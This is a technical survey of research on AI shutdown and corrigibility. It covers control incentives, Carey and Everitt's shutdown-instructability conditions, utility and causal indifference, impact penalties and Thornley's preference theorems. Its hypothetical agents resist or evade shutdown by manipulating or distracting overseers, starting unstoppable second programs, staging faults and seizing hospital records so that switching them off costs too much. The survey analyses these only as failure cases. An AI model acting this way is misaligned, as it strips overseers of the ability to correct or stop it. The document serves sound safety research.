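Carey and colleagues apply control incentives to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It can gain clicks by changing its users' opinions. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks it predicts users would have made if their opinions had stayed the same. This removes the path from the posts through the changed opinions to the payoff, so the system no longer has an incentive to change those opinions.

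In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that the manipulation may continue anyway. Their example is a mobile game in which a system chooses a new player's opponent and earns its payoff from what the player then buys. At first, the player knows that a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive sword are equally good. After losing to a strong opponent who uses the flashy sword, the player overrates it and buys it.

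The proposed remedy works here. The system now has to predict which sword the player would buy based on their original opinion of the two. The player would buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent they met, so the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Losing to an opponent with a mace still makes the player overrate the mace, but it also teaches them how to use one. To apply the remedy, the system has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but kept their original opinion of it. It never observes such a player, because the same match changes both their skill and their opinion.

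All of the system's data fit two predictions. The player might buy the sword, because their opinion hasn't changed, or the mace, because they know how to use it. If the system has learned to predict purchases from skill, it will predict that the player buys the mace, and will keep choosing the opponent that makes players overrate the mace. Even if it finds a few players who can use the mace but whose opinion hasn't changed, they may be unusual. One might be an artist who bought the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of every player on that artist.

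The remedy can still reduce manipulation. In a reader's example in the comments below the post, a system suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on the first panda post with probability 40%, but that click makes them love pandas, so they click on all the others. On average, the five panda posts get 2 clicks and the five cat posts get about 0.97. A system that ignores the change of opinion predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows the cat posts.

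Everitt and colleagues accepted the criticism in part. They renamed the concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means to a goal from control that arises as a side effect or because two variables carry information about each other. Armstrong replied in the discussion below the post that control arising from this shared information is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues listed the issue as one they had yet to analyse.

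The graphical test assumes that the payoff is computed from the correct causal model, so the mace example doesn't contradict it. A trained system has to estimate that model from data, and the data may not be enough to determine what would happen in a case that never occurs. Removing the incentive to influence the stop command is therefore not enough to protect it. The designer also has to check what happens to the commands.

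### Obedience that doesn't protect the human

Even an agent that obeys commands and doesn't try to influence them can harm a human who knows too little. Suppose the human relies on the agent's progress reports and says "stop" only when a report shows a problem. The reports are honest but cover little, showing a problem in only a fifth of the harmful cases and in none of the good ones. The agent obeys, and the human's expected utility is −0.26. A human who understood how little the reports covered would say "stop" even after a report that showed no problem, because there would still be a 65% chance that continuing was harmful.

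Stopping the agent may also fail to stop what it has started. Suppose the agent earns 1 for matching the command and another 1 if a second program does the same work on another company's server. It starts the second program before the human gives any command. When the human says "stop", the agent stops but the second program keeps running. The human gets −0.40, the same as from an agent that always continues.

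Finally, the agent may have made switching it off too harmful. Suppose letting the agent continue has a utility for the human of +1 in 30% of cases, −1 in 60% and −3 in 10%, and the human always knows which case they are in. If stopping the agent has a utility of 0, the human says "stop" in 70% of cases and gets an expected utility of 0.30. Now suppose the agent first takes over a hospital's records, so that switching it off has a utility of −2. The human then says "stop" only in the worst 10% of cases, and their expected utility falls to −0.50, even though the agent obeys every command and the human gives the best command available in every case.

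### Carey and Everitt's three conditions

Carey and Everitt cover all of these failures in one model, the shutdown problem. It is a causal influence diagram with two decisions and a directed path

$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U.$$

The dashed arrows can pass through other variables. D₁ is what the agent does before the command H, and D₂ is what it does afterwards. S = 0 again means that the agent and anything it has set to work have shut down. U is the human's utility, where 0 is neutral. In a long interaction, D₂ can stand for the decision at any one moment and D₁ for all the decisions before it.

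A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** As before, shutdown is certain if someone forces a stop command.
- **Vigilance.** The human says "stop" whenever, on the information they have, their expected utility is lower than it would be with a shutdown. Writing $o_H$ for that information, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid o_H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid o_H]$ implies H = 0. The policy has to ensure this with probability 1.
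- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave the human with non-negative expected utility: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

The conditions rule out the failures as follows:

| Failure | Condition that rules it out |
|---|---|
| The agent pleads when told to stop | Obedience |
| The agent obeys only during inspections | Obedience |
| A second program carries on | Obedience, because S covers everything the agent set to work |
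| The agent distracts the human, or works too fast for them to check | Vigilance |
| The human trusts reports that cover too little | Vigilance |
| Switching the agent off costs too much | Caution |

Vigilance is a condition on what the human does. An agent that causes the human to fail to give a necessary stop command therefore violates it, whether through instrumental control or as a side effect.

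A human can also be vigilant without being well informed. The human with the poor reports could do this by always saying "stop", which would give them 0 instead of −0.26. Carey and Everitt note that a human who knows more about what the agent will do can stay vigilant with fewer stop commands. A vigilant human who lacks information therefore benefits less from the agent, but is no worse off than without it.

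### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility isn't negative. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any information $o_H$ the human might have, and suppose their expected utility is lower than it would be with a shutdown.
2. By vigilance, the human says "stop".
3. By obedience, the system shuts down. Obedience concerns forced commands, but a command has the same effect if the human gives it for their own reasons in the same circumstances.
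4. Since the system shuts down, the human's expected utility is exactly what it would be with a shutdown. This contradicts step 1, so the human's expected utility is never lower than with a shutdown, whatever information they have.
5. Averaging over everything the human might know gives $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$.
6. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the human's expected utility is too.

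The proof doesn't depend on the agent's payoff, on the agent being optimal, or on the human being rational in any other respect. The human can, for example, say "stop" far more often than necessary. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The human in the four-variable example isn't vigilant, because at p = 0.3 they mistakenly say "continue" in 7% of cases, yet an obedient agent still gives them 0.20.

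The guarantee covers only the human whose utility is U. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a user may ask for something unreasonable or harmful, and that designers have to limit the user's control in such cases.

### The chatbot example

Carey and Everitt's chatbot is a small shutdown problem. The user either wants the conversation to continue (L = 1) or doesn't (L = 0), with equal probability. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user, M = 1 or M = 0. An unmanipulated user gives the command that fits their wishes, H = L, and a manipulated one gives the opposite command. The chatbot then sees the command and chooses O = 1 to continue or O = 0 to stop, and its choice takes effect (S = O). The user's utility is

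$$U = S(2L - 1),$$

which is 0 if the chatbot stops, +1 if it continues a welcome conversation and −1 if it continues an unwelcome one.

The *respect-obey* policy leaves the user alone and does as commanded. It continues exactly when the user wants it to, so the user's utility is 1 in half of cases and 0 in the rest, for an expected utility of 1/2. The *manipulate-invert* policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they say. The two reversals cancel out, so it also continues exactly when the user wants it to and has the same expected utility.

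The difference appears if the user's values change. Suppose the user now only wants to be obeyed, so their utility is +1 if the chatbot follows the command (S = H) and −1 if it doesn't. The table gives the results for these two policies and the two other ways of combining their parts. All four are cautious under the original values, because stopping is worth 0.

| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Expected utility | Expected utility if the user wants to be obeyed |
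|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulate-obey | Yes | No | −1/2 | 1 |
| Respect-invert | No | Yes | −1/2 | −1 |
| Manipulate-invert | No | Yes | 1/2 | −1 |

Manipulate-obey and respect-invert each fail one condition and leave the user with −1/2, so neither obedience nor vigilance is enough without the other, even for a cautious agent.

The user is vigilant under manipulate-invert, even though the chatbot makes them say the opposite of what they want, because vigilance depends on what the agent will actually do. This chatbot stops whenever continuing would be harmful, so the user never needs to say "stop". Vigilance alone therefore doesn't protect against manipulation.

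### Stopping at the right times

Manipulate-invert is shutdown aligned, because it stops whenever the human's information shows that it should. Written out, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid o_H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid o_H] \;\Rightarrow\; P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid o_H) = 1.$$

The command doesn't appear in this definition. In the proof above, steps 2 and 3 use vigilance and obedience to show that the system shuts down when it should. A shutdown-aligned policy does this by definition. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so a policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is also beneficial. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but manipulate-invert shows that the reverse isn't true.

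A shutdown-aligned system doesn't need anyone to watch it, but its safety depends on the values it has learned. When the chatbot's user comes to care about being obeyed, manipulate-invert gives them −1, while stopping every time would give them 0 on average.

### Non-obstruction

Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that people want to be able to correct AI systems because a correctable system doesn't get in their way, whatever they turn out to want. He called this property non-obstruction. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that a system might have to be correctable to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt turned both ideas into a theorem.

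Non-obstruction concerns changes to the shutdown problem that give the human a new utility function and a new way of giving commands. For instance, a user who disliked the chatbot might come to like it and stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them, the human does at least as well on average as they would if the system shut down: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$.

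A policy that ever lets the system continue fails this test for some changes, since the human might develop new values and stop paying attention. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only *vigilance-preserving* changes, which leave the human vigilant in every circumstance where they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy passes the test for every such change if and only if it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant.

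One direction follows from the earlier proof. A forced stop command affects the agent the same way whatever the human's values and habits, so an obedient policy remains obedient after the change. We assume the human remains vigilant, and Steps 1 to 5 then show that the human does at least as well as with a shutdown.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails one of the two conditions and construct a human whom it harms:

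- If the policy is disobedient, there is some situation in which a forced stop command might not work. They change the human so that they say "stop" in that situation, and suffer a loss of α whenever the agent disobeys.
- If the policy doesn't ensure vigilance, the human sometimes fails to say "stop" when they should. They change the human's values so that continuing in such a situation costs them α.

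In both cases the changes preserve vigilance, and α can be as large as we like. If α is large enough, the human would do better with a shutdown, however rare the failure is.

The theorem doesn't require caution, because non-obstruction compares the human's utility with their utility under shutdown, not with 0. The agent that took over the hospital's records leaves the human with a utility of −0.50, but a shutdown would leave them with −2. Such an agent can be non-obstructive because it has made shutdown so harmful.

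Carey and Everitt show that shutdown instructable policies are non-obstructive for a strictly larger set of changes than shutdown-aligned ones. This is a reason for designers to prefer obedience to shutdown alignment when they can have only one. It matters most when the designers may have misunderstood what the human wants, because correcting such a mistake has much the same effect as a change in values.

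### How this compares with corrigibility

Shutdown instructability is a variant of corrigibility, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues defined informally in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it builds new agents.

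For shutdown, obedience covers most of this. The stop command has to work, so the agent can't leave a broken stop button unrepaired, and any agents it has built must stop too.

Vigilance and caution together only partly enforce the ban on manipulation. They stop the agent from using threats, deception or silence to avoid a necessary shutdown, but it can still manipulate the human about other things if it does enough good to make up for it. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not shut it down, because they are better off on balance with it running.

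Soares and colleagues also refer to what the agent *attempts*, while shutdown instructability depends only on what the agent does and what follows. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, stays closer to the original idea and calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. Carey and Everitt argue that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test, because it requires no access to the agent's internals and no assumption that the agent maximises anything. But the result holds only for the human and interaction tested, since the same agent might keep one operator vigilant and overwhelm another.

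### Can an agent meet these conditions?

Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility. To check them directly, a designer would have to know what the human values, and could then just build an agent to maximise that. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves, and agree that a method that takes the human's utility function as an input would not solve the problem.

They reply that some methods could bring an agent closer to meeting the conditions without full knowledge of human values. To help the human stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, developers could train the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies. To make an agent cautious, developers could penalise it for large or irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on human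 values, but the agent must understand what counts as shutting down, which is hard to define for a system that has delegated its work or runs an electricity network.

This reply treats the three conditions as a goal for other methods, not as instructions for building a safe agent. It leaves open whether any of these methods works well enough. For instance, an agent that explains its plans helps only if the human can follow the explanation and the agent leaves nothing out.

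A real person also can't be expected to be vigilant with probability 1. Carey and Everitt accept that existing methods will sometimes fall short of this, and leave for future work the question of when something close to vigilance is safe enough.

The proof of the benefit theorem gives a partial answer. Suppose the agent is obedient and cautious, but the human fails to say "stop" when they should in a fraction η of cases. If such a lapse lowers the human's utility by at most B on average, compared with a shutdown, their expected utility is at least −ηB. In the four-variable example, B is 1. At p = 0.05 and q = 0.9, the human mistakenly says "continue" in 9.5% of cases, so their expected utility is at least −0.095; the actual value is −0.05.

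Rare lapses are therefore tolerable if the designers can limit the harm from each one. The non-obstruction theorem requires probability 1 because it covers every set of values the human might have, including some on which a single lapse is catastrophic. If an agent could do irreversible damage before the human gives another command, a single lapse might be catastrophic even by an ordinary human's values, and a small η would then offer little reassurance.

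## Objectives that produce the wanted response

A designer can give an agent a response incentive on the stop command by rewarding it for obeying. Objective (b) does this with a reward of 1 for matching the command and 0 otherwise, but the rewards for obeying the two commands don't have to be equal. Suppose the agent gets a reward of *a* for continuing after "continue", *s* for stopping after "stop", and 0 for a mismatch. If both commands sometimes occur, obeying is the only optimal policy for any positive *a* and *s*.

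In practice a will often be larger than s, because an agent that continues also gets its work done. Let a = 2 and s = 1, and keep p = 0.3 and q = 0.9. The human says "continue" 34% of the time, so an obedient agent's expected payoff is 0.34 × 2 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.34. If, as before, the agent can distract the human at an earlier decision D₁, doing so raises the chance of "continue" to 67% and the expected payoff to 1.67. The agent's only optimal policy is to distract the human and then obey every command, which causes the human the same harm as before.

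In general, if the agent's action at D₁ raises the probability of "continue" by Δ, its payoff rises by (a − s)Δ. When s is greater than a, the agent therefore gains by making "continue" less likely. With a = 1 and s = 2, for example, an agent could raise its payoff from 1.66 to 1.83 by alarming the human into cancelling half of the work they would have approved. To remove any gain from influencing the command, a and s must be exactly equal.

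The arrow from H to R gives the agent its reason to obey, but it also completes the path D₁ → H → R, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the command. Deleting the arrow doesn't help, because that would also remove the reason to obey. Everitt and colleagues split the incentive into two parts: whether controlling the variable is useful, and whether the agent can control it. A designer can work on either part. Utility indifference balances the payoffs so that controlling the command isn't useful, while causal indifference has the agent plan as if it couldn't influence the command.

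### Utility indifference

To set a equal to s by hand, the designer must know in advance how much the agent will earn by continuing, which varies from case to case. Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 adding a compensating reward to the agent's objective to provide this balance, and Soares and colleagues developed the idea in 2015. Carey and Everitt write it as an algorithm with two payoff functions. $R^N$ is the payoff for normal work, and $R^S$, which applies after a stop command, is −k if the system keeps running and 0 if it shuts down.

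1. For each way of making the earlier decision D₁, find the best rule for the later decision D₂, with $R^N$ as the payoff after "continue" and $R^S$ as the payoff after "stop".
2. Using that rule, compute the compensation $f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0]$.
3. Choose the policy that maximises the expected value of $H R^N + (1-H)(R^S + f)$.

(The published algorithm has $R^N$ in place of $R^S$ in the third step, apparently a misprint.) With the rule from step 1, the expected payoff simplifies to

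$$P(H{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1].$$

The probabilities of the two commands no longer affect the agent's expected utility. If continuing earns 2, the agent expects 2 after either command, so it gains nothing by distracting the human. It still has a reason to obey at D₂, because f depends only on what it did at D₁, and it loses k if it continues after a stop command.

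The size of k matters when the agent isn't sure which command the human gave. Suppose a message is garbled and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the message was "stop". If the agent continues, it gains 2 with probability 0.99 and loses k with probability 0.01, so it shuts down only if k is above 198. A designer who wants the agent to shut down in every such case must also accept many needless shutdowns.

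The balance can fail because the formula conditions on the command. Suppose the work yields a reward of 3 on easy days and 1 on hard days, the two are equally common, and the human's commands are independent of the difficulty. Then $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$ is 2. If the agent can stage a fault on every hard day, so that the human always says "stop" on those days, "continue" comes only on easy days and the expectation rises to 3. The compensation then brings every stopped day up to 3 as well, so the agent has a reason to stage the faults even though they don't make its work more productive. Carey and Everitt credit indifference methods with removing the instrumental control incentive on the command, but this example shows that utility indifference can fail to do so when the command carries information about the reward from the work.

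A second weakness is that at D₁ the agent plans as though the human will never say "stop". Suppose it can start a second program that nobody can switch off and that raises the payoff for continuing from 2 to 3. The agent will start it to get the higher payoff. After a stop command, the program keeps running and the agent incurs the penalty k, but the compensation is then 3 + k. This cancels the penalty, so making k larger does not deter the agent. For similar reasons, the agent has no incentive to maintain equipment that is useful only during a shutdown, or to keep the human well informed.

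Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 lists four assumptions under which utility indifference works:

1. Any policy whose earlier part maximises $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$ keeps the human vigilant.
2. After any such earlier part, the agent is still able to obey the commands that actually occur.
3. Both commands have positive probability under every policy.
4. Every policy is cautious.

For some k, the algorithm then returns a policy that is cautious, keeps the human vigilant and obeys every command that actually occurs. It may still ignore a stop command that someone forces in other circumstances. The second program violates assumption 2. The result depends mostly on assumption 1, which takes for granted that an agent with no interest in the command will do nothing to spoil it.

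### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor's version, from 2016, replaces conditioning on the command with intervening on it. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

It therefore prepares for both commands but plans as if its earlier decision had no effect on which one it receives. In the diagram, this cuts only the path from D₁ to H.

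Staging faults no longer helps, because forcing H to 1 on every day gives an average of 2 whatever the agent does to the human's judgement. The agent also no longer has a reason to start the second program if k is greater than 1. Starting it scores 3 under do(H = 1) and −k under do(H = 0), a total of 3 − k, while leaving it alone scores 2 + 0 = 2.

Proposition 17 makes two assumptions: first, that for every sufficiently large k, the policies that maximise this sum are cautious and keep the human vigilant; and second, that at least one obedient policy exists. Under these assumptions, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy for some k. The second assumption is much weaker than its counterpart for utility indifference, because it requires only that some earlier action preserve the ability to obey, rather than every earlier action that utility indifference might recommend. The result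 is also stronger, because the agent obeys forced commands as well as those the human would have given, whether or not both commands ever occur naturally.

A simple way to train for this objective is to let a coin toss decide the command in each training episode. The agent's earlier actions then can't affect the command, and the average payoff is exactly half the sum above. But after training, the agent works with a human whose commands it can affect, and nothing in its training has taught it to be careful about affecting them.

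Carey and Everitt's counterexample to both kinds of indifference relies on this gap. An agent can manipulate a human who wants it to continue half the time. Without manipulation, the human always gives the command that matches their wishes. A manipulated human fails to say "stop" in half of the cases when they want the agent to stop. Manipulation also earns the agent a small bonus γ, regardless of the command.

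Under either method the agent collects the bonus, however small it is, and then obeys. If continuing is worth 1.5 to the human when they want it and −4 when they don't, their expected utility is −1/4, compared with 3/4 without the manipulation. Like the agent that worked too fast for anyone to check, this agent has no reason to avoid changing the command, even though it isn't trying to change it.

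### Path-specific objectives and impact penalties

Causal indifference is a special case of a path-specific objective, under which an agent optimises its payoff while disregarding its effects along certain paths. Carey discusses this technique and two others, removing an observation and penalising the agent's impact on a variable, in a thesis chapter that is an earlier version of the June 2025 revision of the incentives paper.

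Removing an observation can eliminate a response incentive, and adding a useful observation can create one, but neither change controls what the agent does to the variable beforehand. Path-specific objectives and impact penalties address that problem in opposite ways.

A path-specific objective holds a delicate variable fixed during planning. It suits designers who object to deliberate influence on the variable but accept that it may drift. For example, a designer may welcome users of a recommender system discovering new interests, as long as the system isn't steering them. As Carey notes, the method works only if the variable is robust to unintentional influence, and when that holds is an open question. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable has little practical value if another variable acts as a proxy for it. An agent that disregards its effect on the stop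 command may still have a reason to keep the human cheerful, because cheerful people may say "stop" less often.

An impact penalty subtracts λ times the distance between the variable's actual value and the value it would have had under some baseline policy. The agent that works fast for a bonus of 0.1 changes a third of the commands. If each changed command counts as a distance of 1, the expected penalty is 0.33λ, so the agent slows down if λ is above about 0.30.

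The penalty does this by making the agent's objective depend on the command. Carey points out that adding such a penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects, because the agent gains by keeping the variable close to its baseline. A designer may want this incentive in a recommender system that has to counteract political manipulation by others, but it is riskier for a stop command. If the baseline is the human's past pattern of commands, the agent has an incentive to prevent any change in that pattern, even when the human changes it because they have noticed a new danger.

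Both techniques may also require facts that nobody can observe directly, such as what a user would have clicked on, or what an overseer would have said, if the agent had acted differently. Carey cites work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who infer such clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, under certain assumptions. For impact penalties, experiments can instead measure how often each command occurs under the baseline and under the agent's policy, and the penalty can depend on the difference between these two distributions. But the agent would then incur no penalty for moving some stop commands from harmful days to good ones, as long as the total stayed the same.

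### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises an ordinary payoff R, but only among shutdown instructable policies, those that are obedient, cautious and certain to keep the human vigilant. It therefore doesn't depend on finding a payoff that leads to safe behaviour indirectly. Proposition 19, whose proof is immediate, states that the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy if at least one exists.

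Neither the agent that manipulates for a bonus nor the one that starts an unstoppable program can pass this test. But a designer would again need to know the human's true utility to run the algorithm directly.

Another problem is that the algorithm can return an agent that does nothing, as it does in the four-variable example. The human there occasionally slips, so they aren't vigilant if the agent does as commanded. They are vigilant if the agent always stops, because then no stop command is ever needed. Always stopping is the only one of the four deterministic policies that meets the constraints, so the algorithm chooses it however much reward R gives for working.

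A designer could tolerate some lapses. At p = 0.3, lapses occur in 7% of cases with an obedient agent that leaves the human alone, and in 38.5% with one that always distracts the human. A limit of 10% allows the first agent and rules out the second. But if R is still higher for continuing, the optimal agent will distract the human on roughly one occasion in ten, which raises the lapse rate to exactly 10%. The agent has reason to use any tolerance in the constraint, so the designer should set it at a level of manipulation they could accept.

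### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asked which general features of an agent's preferences make it interfere with a shutdown button. In his set-up, pressing the button shuts the agent down at once. The agent's only decision comes earlier, when it can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it.

The first theorem says that an agent which prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one which prefers it pressed will try to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out its six assumptions. In plain words, they are:

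- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Moving probability between equally good results makes no difference to it.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
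- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

The proof depends on the third assumption because tampering shifts probability from the worse result to the better one. For example, for the agent with a = 2 and s = 1, distracting the human makes the higher-reward command more likely.

An agent that had no preference about the button would escape this theorem. The second theorem shows that such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can end up with 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run, because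 it prefers 4 facts to 3 in a short run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about how long it runs.

This fragility also appeared with a and s, where the agent was neutral only when the two were exactly equal. Utility indifference avoids it by adjusting the compensation whenever the options change, which violates the first of the six assumptions.

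Thornley's third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to control whether it shuts down. Suppose it would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 facts in the next period, which seems a modest amount of patience for a useful agent. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down now and spending one more period discovering nothing and then shutting down. Then it prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts later to discovering 50 now and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. A patient agent will also make sacrifices to *cause* a shutdown if it prefers shutting down to the run it expects otherwise.

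*Revisiting the shutdown problem* disputes the last of the six assumptions for agents that care about human preferences. Thornley accepts that developers could try to train an aversion to tampering, but doubts that they could rely on it. An agent can interfere with a button by blocking it, arguing, making threats, building a decoy or getting another agent to do the job. Training against each of these methods may produce only specific aversions that don't cover other methods. The aversion may also be too weak to withstand a larger temptation than any in training, and the third theorem suggests that patient agents will give up a lot to get their way. This seems right as a warning against relying on the aversion alone, though it doesn't show that such training is useless.

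### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, one of the conditions in these theorems. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a *preferential gap* between two prospects. It prefers neither but isn't indifferent between them, so a small improvement to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length and preferential gaps between runs of different lengths.

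Suppose an agent will discover 5 facts if a human stops it early and 10 if the human doesn't. The human will stop it with probability 0.66. The agent can halve that probability by putting in some effort, but it will then discover one fewer fact in either case.

| | Facts if stopped | Facts if not stopped | Chance of a stop | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 0.66 | 6.70 |
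| Interfere | 4 | 9 | 0.33 | 7.35 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts it discovers interferes with the button. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, and interfering is worse at each length because it yields 4 facts instead of 5, or 9 instead of 10. If the agent also never chooses an option that is worse at every length, it leaves the button alone. It can still be useful, because it tries to discover as many facts as it can in a run of any given length.

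Thornley and four colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). Their reward shrinks each time an agent repeats a run length it has already chosen in the same series of episodes. The best policy under this reward varies the length at random and does the task well at every length. Simple agents in small grid worlds learned to do both, but this is only weak evidence about a large model that has learned many other things before this training begins. Thornley developed the theory further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), where POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites both papers, proposes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation.

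A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent may trade its way into a loss. It could swap a long run with 10 facts for a short run with 5, since it prefers neither, and then swap that for a long run with 9, which is worse than what it started with. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. But its choices then depend on its history, and after enough choices it may act as if it preferred some run lengths to others.

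A more practical worry is that the protection works only if interfering leaves the agent worse off. If interfering makes no difference to the agent's payoff, the agent has no preference and may interfere. If interfering increases the payoff, the agent will interfere. The proposal therefore fails in the same example as both kinds of indifference, where the agent can work too fast for the human to check. The agent gets its bonus of 0.1 whether or not the human later stops it, so working fast is better at every length, and Thornley's agent works fast.

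The proposal also doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to obey. In Thornley's set-up, the button shuts the agent down automatically. If shutdown instead depended on a second decision, as in the earlier examples, the agent would be choosing between a shorter run and a longer one, with no preference between them. Ignoring a "stop" command would be permissible, so the command would have no response incentive. Designers would have to add one, for example by penalizing the agent for continuing to run after the command, or build a cut-off that works without the agent's cooperation.

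### Later constructions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds incomplete preferences to its assistance game, and requires that blocking a shutdown always be a dominated choice once the human has asked for one. Under "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Applied to shutdown, they would act like an infinitely large k, so no reward for work could make disobedience optimal. But with the garbled message above, such an agent would shut down at any chance of a stop command, even one in a billion. It would be useful only if it could sometimes rule the command out completely.

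Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also relies on strict priorities. Its agent has five separate objectives, in descending order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and earning the task reward. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game with partial observation. Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, and bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

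Putting truthfulness and switch access above the task partly protects the human's vigilance, which the indifference methods do not ensure. But the agent that works too fast does not lie or interfere with the switch, so only the low-impact objective could slow it down, and only if the designers' measure of impact includes the human's chance to check the work.

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes an existing goal and constructs a corrigible version of it. For each action, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving anything up. That prediction also sets its reward when it accepts an update, so it gains nothing by preventing one. This resembles the compensating reward in utility indifference, but the agent considers only the immediate decision, so it has no reason to manipulate later predictions. Hudson proves that the transformation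 works for any goal that can be made corrigible, does not reduce performance, and can extend to new agents that the first one creates. In two grid-world experiments, agents learned the transformed goals and behaved as intended.

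## How learning agents treat interruption

The designs so far assume an agent that is optimal for its objective. A trained system may not be, because some common learning algorithms settle on a suboptimal policy when people interrupt the agent during training. The theorem about response incentives also covers only one decision, whereas interruptions recur throughout a run.

### Repeated decisions

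The two ways that Everitt and colleagues suggest for applying the theorem to many decisions give different pictures of the stop command.

The first diagram treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, Π. This suits a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. But the agent chooses its policy before anyone gives a command, so no command has an information link to Π. A command therefore can't have a response incentive in this diagram, even if every optimal policy obeys it, because the obedience is part of the policy. Only facts already fixed when the agent chooses its policy, such as the rule a supervisor uses to interrupt, can have a response incentive.

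The second way is to analyse one action and assume a policy for all the others. The command can then stay upstream of the decision, but the answer depends on what the analyst assumes. Suppose one part of a system sees the command and writes a note, and a second part sees only the note and decides whether to continue. The system earns 1 if that decision matches the command. If the analyst assumes that the second part always continues, the note has no effect and the first part has no reason to respond to the command. If the analyst assumes that it follows the note, the first part has to copy the command into the note. If both parts are free to choose and both commands sometimes occur, the note depends on the command under every optimal pair of policies.

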